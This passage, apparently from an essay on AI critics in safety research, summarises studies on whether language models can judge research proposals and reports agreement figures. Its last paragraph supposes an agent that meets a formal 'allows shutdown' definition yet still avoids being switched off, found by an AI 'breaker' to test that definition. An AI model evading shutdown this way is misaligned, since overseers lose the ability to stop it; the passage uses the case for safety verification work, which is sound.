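Human critics are scarce, and AI systems could supply many more, as researchers in the debate programme hope. How useful AI critics are depends partly on whether they can tell good research from bad. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested this with proposals for empirical AI safety research written by a language model. Four experienced researchers read each set of proposals, scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores.

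Baig and colleagues found that before discussion, researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53 percent of the time. Afterwards they agreed 68 percent of the time, counting only judgements they felt strongly confident about. The study compared each pair of researchers with the other pair, so the gain can't come just from two people persuading each other. Some of the disagreements they resolved were substantive, and others came from misreading a proposal. This supports having critics talk to each other before they deliver a verdict, which the anonymous reviewers of a paper rarely do.

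For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept 92 comparisons in which the scores differed by at least two points. They estimated that a human researcher would match these labels 77 percent of the time. The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, matched 60 percent, or about 55 of the 92. Random guessing would do at least that well about 4 percent of the time, so the score is weak evidence that the model had any judgement of this kind. The other models' results were indistinguishable from chance.

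Baig and colleagues report that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. With 92 comparisons, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, so small differences between models could be due to chance.

Both the researchers and the models may be able to do better. In the online discussion of *TASTE*, a reader estimated that the researchers had spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and noted that the model used little text to reason and could not search the web. Fable 5 also scored higher, at 69 percent, on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when two proposals answer the same question, models give too much weight to how closely each one answers it.

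AI systems do much better when they get feedback from experiments. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) had models design a series of experiments on eight AI research problems, and a separate coding agent carried them out. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much compute as the best human expert to reach the same result. It could see the outcome of each experiment before designing the next, whereas a model that compares two written proposals gets no such feedback.

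Researchers can therefore use an AI critic for formal work without trusting its taste if they ask it for objections that someone can check, like the errors agents found in the CLEVER audit. An AI breaker could likewise search for an agent that satisfies a definition of "allows shutdown" and still avoids being switched off. A proof assistant could confirm that the agent satisfies the definition, and the two rivals would then have to decide whether the definition should exclude it.
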